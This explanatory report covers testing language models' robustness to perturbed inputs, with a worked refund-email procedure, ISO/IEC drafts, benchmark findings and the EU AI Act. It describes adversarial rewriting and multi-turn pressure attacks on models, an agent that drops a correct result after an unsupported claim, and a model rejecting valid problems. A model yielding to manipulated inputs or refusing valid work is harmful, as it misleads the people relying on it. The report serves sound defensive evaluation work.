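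The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) apply a similar idea to neural networks, the type of program that includes language models. Their 2023 standard on mathematical proofs of robustness, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, defines a domain as a set of possible inputs described by attributes. The attributes could include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels for a face detector, or a maximum sentence length for a system that processes text.

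A later part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical testing, which is the more practical option for large language models. The 2025 version was a draft. It treats robustness within the intended domain separately from robustness outside it. For a recogniser of German speech, background noise is a problem within the domain, while Austrian German may be outside it. Performance can also change with the mix of speakers. If designers expect equal numbers of men and women, the system may perform differently when 80% of the speakers are men. The sum above describes the same effect, with groups of speakers in place of intensities.

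The draft allows several criteria for calling a system robust:

- The drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions is below a limit.
- The share of failed tests for a particular perturbation is below a limit.
- The estimated probability of violating a stated requirement is below a critical value.

The first, like a relative cutoff, can make a weak system look robust. The third is the closest to an expected failure rate, provided the tests reflect how often each perturbation occurs. Organisations set and justify the limits themselves before testing, so two organisations could both follow the draft while one accepts failure in 1% of cases and the other in 20%.

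### A procedure for language models

The following steps combine these methods for an example company that wants to use model A, the invented model whose accuracy declines gradually, to calculate refunds from customers' emails.

1. **Describe the operating conditions.** The company samples real emails and records how many stray sentences and misspellings each one contains. It records the two together, because a message with many of one may also have many of the other. Rare, heavily perturbed emails need a deliberate search. A random sample of 299 emails with none at the worst level shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are at that level. If the model fails on 60% of those, they could still add 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate.

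2. **Choose the cutoff from the cost of failure.** If a wrong refund costs four times as much as a correct one saves, the cutoff is 80% accuracy. The company also decides what overall failure rate it will tolerate. It fixes both before testing, as ISO/IEC's draft requires for thresholds in general.

3. **Test each perturbation alone and in combination.** The draft requires separate tests where possible, and further tests of meaningful combinations. The sampled emails show which combinations are meaningful, so the company can skip most of the thousands of others. Suppose that model A's accuracy reaches 80% at 9.5 stray sentences or at 19% misspelled words, and that the tests of combinations support a straight trade-off between the two.

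4. **Use the cautious end of the interval.** With 100 problems near the crossing, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the 9.5 sentences is about 7.4. With 400 problems it is about 8.4, so the company gains an extra sentence of tolerance by testing more. The same calculation with 400 problems gives about 17% for misspellings.

5. **Reserve a margin.** The interval covers only the luck of the draw in the tests. The company therefore divides both limits by a further factor to allow for anything the tests left out. A factor of 1.5 gives about 5.6 sentences and 11% misspellings. Under the straight trade-off, an email with 3 stray sentences and 4% misspellings is then inside the limit, and one with 4 sentences and 6% misspellings is outside it.

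6. **Specify what happens outside the limit.** The system could pass the email to a member of staff or ask the customer to restate the request. It must not simply answer as usual.

The factor in step 5 is a judgement, but a model whose accuracy drops steeply past its critical intensity, like the invented model B, needs either a larger factor than model A or a stricter check on its inputs.

Step 6 works only if the system can detect emails outside the limit. A program can easily count words and estimate the share of misspellings, but deciding which sentences are irrelevant takes judgement. It may be better to base the limit on total length, which is less closely related to the harm but much easier to check.

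ISO/IEC's draft recognises handing over to a human operator as a way to achieve robustness, in which case the detector that triggers the handover also needs testing. Under the second set of operating conditions, a detector that catches every request at level 5 lowers the failure rate among the remaining requests from 3.6% to 1.9%. A detector that misses one in ten still lowers it to 2.0%. False alarms could be a bigger problem than misses. If that second detector also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700 requests, it sends staff 485 requests by mistake, compared with the 270 it flags correctly.

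## Why might a measured margin not hold in deployment?

The refund company in the previous section derived its limits from samples of its own emails and tests of one model. Those limits protect it only if future emails contain the kinds of perturbation it tested and customers don't choose their words to make the model fail. The system also has to stay the same, and the damage from one message must not carry over to the next. Finally, the company has to recognise emails that fall outside its limits.

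### Perturbations that nobody tested

A margin is a poor guide to types of perturbation that nobody tested, because a model's thresholds differ between types. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. They inserted 13 types of perturbation and ran eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the original and altered tasks. They counted a run as successful only if the final answer was right and the reasoning was valid.

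Replacing scientific terms, units or symbols lowered the average success rate by 5 to 6 points. Leaving out a necessary condition lowered it by 21 points, altering data lowered it by 44, and presenting a correlation as a cause lowered it by 67. A team that had tested only changes to terms, units and symbols would not have known about the larger losses.

Some of these losses may overstate the harm, because only the original answer counted as correct. If someone alters a measurement and nothing else in the task reveals the true value, a model that calculates correctly from the altered value is still marked wrong.

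No test can include every type of perturbation, but a company can estimate how often it will meet new ones. Suppose its staff sort 1,000 emails by their main perturbation, and 12 types turn up exactly once. The chance that the next email contains a type missing from the sample is then about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, by the Good–Turing estimate. If the model fails on half of the emails with new types, they add about 0.6 percentage points to its failure rate. The estimate assumes that future emails come from the same mix of customers, so the company should repeat the exercise when it enters a new market or starts to accept attachments.

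### Average inputs and chosen ones

A threshold from random perturbations describes a typical message. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can keep rewriting a message until the model makes a mistake. Suppose that, at some intensity, a model fails on 1% of the possible versions of each problem. Someone who tries k versions at random finds at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.99^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 299. 299 is also the number of failure-free trials needed to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence.

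The average failure rate doesn't show how exposed a model is, because very different patterns can produce the same 1%. This table gives the attacker's chance of success under two of them:

| Pattern | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 299 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem fails on 1% of its versions | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| One problem in 100 fails on all its versions | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

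A test with one random version of each problem can't tell these patterns apart, but a test with many versions of each can.

Attackers can also search for harmful inputs instead of trying random ones. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) applies two kinds of search to reasoning models. One uses a model's internal calculations, and the other uses rules of thumb and the model's responses. Latent reasoning models, which reason in vectors, were generally less robust to the resulting inputs than models with a written chain of thought, especially when the search had access to the internal calculations. Zou and colleagues' random noise also did more harm to latent reasoning on arithmetic, so in this case random and searched perturbations lead to the same ranking.

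Random and searched changes may still differ greatly in how much harm they do. Aravindan and Kejriwal describe earlier research in which many models were surprisingly robust to spelling mistakes, scanning errors and synonyms. In other research they cite, adversarial changes to code-reasoning tasks lowered accuracy by more than 42%. This contrast is consistent with the calculation above, but the tasks also differed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of searching for harmful changes. A fair comparison would apply random and searched changes of the same type and intensity to the same problems.

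An attacker can choose the type of perturbation as well as the wording. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most resisted much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine, and the effect of social pressure varied by model. An average over several kinds of pressure would understate the risk from a user who finds the one that works.

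Where users have a reason to cheat, the company needs a second threshold, found by a search, and should report how many attempts the search made. It can also limit users' attempts. If customers can resubmit a claim only twice, they have three attempts, and the chance of success in the table's first row is about 3%. A limit won't stop someone who can practise on another copy of the same model.

### New models, prompts and tools

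A margin is measured on one system, and an upgrade can reduce it. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 succeeded on 96.4% of one set of original tasks, compared with 94.8% for the older GPT-5.5. When a false scientific premise was added to the tasks, GPT-5.6's success rate fell to 65.4% and GPT-5.5's to 73.5%. A company that upgraded for the higher score on the original tasks would have deployed a system that handled false premises worse.

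The size of this gap is uncertain. In a separate experiment on repeated perturbations, GPT-5.6 lost 31.0 points and GPT-5.5 lost 26.8 after one false premise, and both lost about 72 after three. GPT-5.6 lost slightly less than GPT-5.5 when the perturbation targeted the conclusion. Upgrades can also make a model more robust. In Yang and Wang's engineering tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every impossible design, while Opus 5 had accepted most of them.

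Changes to the setup around a model can also alter its margin. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites a finding that small changes in phrasing shifted accuracy by between −42.1% and +35.3%, so editing the system prompt could plausibly move a threshold in either direction. The amount of reasoning can matter too, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which more compute at inference improved robustness, but only in some settings. Adding a search tool exposes the model to errors in retrieved documents, which tests that vary only the user's message don't cover.

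The company should therefore record the exact model version, system prompt, tools and settings alongside the margin, and retest when any of them changes. A retest can be fairly small if it reuses problems near the old limit. Suppose that, out of all the retest problems, the new version fails 7.5% that the old one solved and solves 2.5% that the old one failed, a net loss of 5 percentage points. A retest with about 310 problems would have an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5% significance level.

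### Repeated exposure in long tasks

The refund limits apply to single emails, but an agent can encounter a perturbation at any turn of a long task. If each turn has a 10% chance of containing one, a 3-turn task contains at least one 27% of the time, and a 13-turn task does 75% of the time. The 13-turn task has a 38% chance of containing two or more.

Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing one, two or three perturbations of the same type at different turns. These are the average losses in success rate across the eight models, in percentage points:

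| Perturbation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific terms replaced | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| Necessary condition left out | 14.7 | 26.6 | 28.5 |
| False premise | 26.9 | 48.2 | 60.9 |
| Altered data | 36.2 | 43.9 | 51.9 |
| Unsuitable method suggested | 44.8 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| Statement that contradicts earlier results | 59.2 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| Correlation presented as a cause | 87.7 | 89.6 | 90.1 |

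The losses from one perturbation differ from those in the main experiment, probably because only some tasks have enough suitable turns for three.

The multiplication rule predicts the combined effect of false premises almost exactly. If the models' success rate on the original tasks was 94%, as in the main experiment, they keep 71% of that rate after one false premise. Multiplying by 71% again for each further premise predicts losses of 46 points for two premises and 60 for three, and the measured losses are 48 and 61. The rule doesn't work for every type of perturbation. For altered data, it predicts a loss of 72 points from three perturbations, 20 more than the measured loss. Adding a second unsuitable method increased the loss considerably, but adding a third didn't increase it further. Confusing correlation with cause just once was enough to cause close to the maximum loss.

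Results for individual models are noisier. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 21 points with one wrong citation, 7 with two and 4 with three. Repetition is unlikely to have helped the model, so some of these figures may come from very few tasks.

The effect of a perturbation also depended on when it occurred. Replacing terms lowered scores by about 3 points early in a task and 10 points late in it, perhaps because the model had fewer turns left to notice and correct the problem. Other perturbations did visible harm only after a delay. With wrong citations, 74% of failures first appeared at least two turns later. Among effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% lasted until the end of the task.

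For long tasks, a limit should therefore cover the total exposure across all turns. The operator can also divide a task into parts, check each part's results, and start the next part from the checked results without the earlier conversation. The low rate of recovery suggests this would be worth trying, although it would not help if the checks missed an error.

### Can a system tell that it has left the safe region?

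Agents often continue as usual when something has gone wrong. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, altered data lowered the eight models' success rates by 34 to 53 percentage points, but the share of turns that advanced the task fell by less than 4 points. An operator who monitored only task progress would have seen almost no change.

In one of their examples, an agent abandons a correct result. It calculates that a spacecraft needs 259 days to reach Mars. A review note then claims, without any calculation, that a panel of experts accepts a figure twice as large. The agent adopts 519 days and finishes the report.

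Having a system decline to answer when its confidence is low helps only if wrong answers come with lower confidence than right ones, including under perturbation. Li and colleagues tested a defence that uses a model's confidence to help it resist pressure. The defence had worked for standard models but failed for reasoning models, whose long chains of thought made them overconfident. Random confidence values worked better than those extracted from the model.

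Stability may be a better signal. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds distracting text to a prompt and adjusts the model's confidence according to how much its answer and uncertainty change. Across six models and seven classification benchmarks, this reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 23% to 7%.

However, a small gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful detector. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and always reports 80% confidence has no gap, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The benchmarks also tested text classification, which is simpler than multi-step reasoning. The hypothetical model C, which ignores every added sentence, would look perfectly stable while missing the sentences that matter.

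Confidence scores can fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts scores using one set of questions and tests them on another. Its statistical guarantee does not apply when the two sets contain different kinds of questions. One version of the method was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. The main version held up better. When the language changed, its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw probabilities.

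This invented example shows how a detector that works well on light perturbations can fail on heavy ones. The detector wrongly flags 10% of correct answers in both cases, but heavy perturbation makes the model confidently wrong, so the detector catches fewer errors.

| Per 1,000 answers | Light perturbation | Heavy perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 300 |
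| Share of wrong answers flagged | 70% | 30% |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 90 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that reach users | 30 | 210 |
| Failure rate among answers that reach users | 3.6% | 25% |

False alarms can be just as serious, as with gpt-oss-120b, which rejected more valid engineering problems than impossible ones.

Scoring methods may also discourage models from declining to answer. *I-CALM* (2026) cites recent work arguing that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. If a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, always answering gets the best score. A penalty for wrong answers can make declining score better when the model is unsure, and researchers can base the penalty, like the accuracy cutoff, on how serious a mistake would be.

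A company that relies on a detector should test it at every intensity and count both misses and false alarms. Checks that don't depend on the model's confidence are safer where they exist. For example, an ordinary program can catch an excessive refund by comparing it with the price in the order record.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, security measures must also address inputs designed to make the model fail.

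The article sets no cutoff, intensity or permitted failure rate. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't explicitly require them to include accuracy under perturbation. In the preamble, *Recital 75* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) mentions unexpected situations and suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2024) finds shortcomings in the robustness provisions and calls for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

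Article 15 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
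| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments leave the wording of Article 15 unchanged but narrow where it applies. The European Commission can limit how far it applies to products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so it will matter whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The refund company's system probably isn't high-risk, in which case Article 15 would not apply to it.

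Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects for which it has requested standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. They missed the August 2025 deadline, according to the Commission's *Scope and objectives*. DIN, the German standards body, reports on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework* that work on a related part, on accuracy, began only on 4 August 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 15.

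A standard could specify how to test robustness without setting how much is enough, as ISO/IEC's draft does. Buyers would still benefit if providers had to publish a named version's accuracy at stated perturbation intensities, the number of tests, and whether the perturbations were random or found by search.

### Is an imperfect margin better than none?

A company that hasn't measured a margin still has to choose a model, and if it relies on accuracy on clean inputs, it can choose the wrong one, as it might have between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Even a rough test would warn a company of this risk if its users often start from false premises. An inexact limit can also be useful. In the previous section's example, a detector that missed a tenth of the most heavily perturbed requests still lowered the failure rate from 3.6% to 2.0%.

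A company may trust the margin and drop its other safeguards. Suppose staff had been checking every answer and catching half of the mistakes, which cut the share of customers who got a wrong answer from 3.6% to 1.8%. If the company stops these checks when it introduces the detector, 2.0% of the remaining answers are wrong, which is no improvement. If an untested perturbation then raises that rate to 3.0%, customers who receive those answers are worse off than they were before anyone measured a margin.

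This is a reason to keep the checks more than a reason not to measure the margin, but a company may have wanted a margin so that it could save on checks. The measurement is more reliable as a reason to reject a system than as a reason to trust one, because testing more types of perturbation can reveal new failures in a system that had passed but can't undo failures already found. The company should therefore keep checking a random sample of answers and reduce the checks only as the results on real messages support it.
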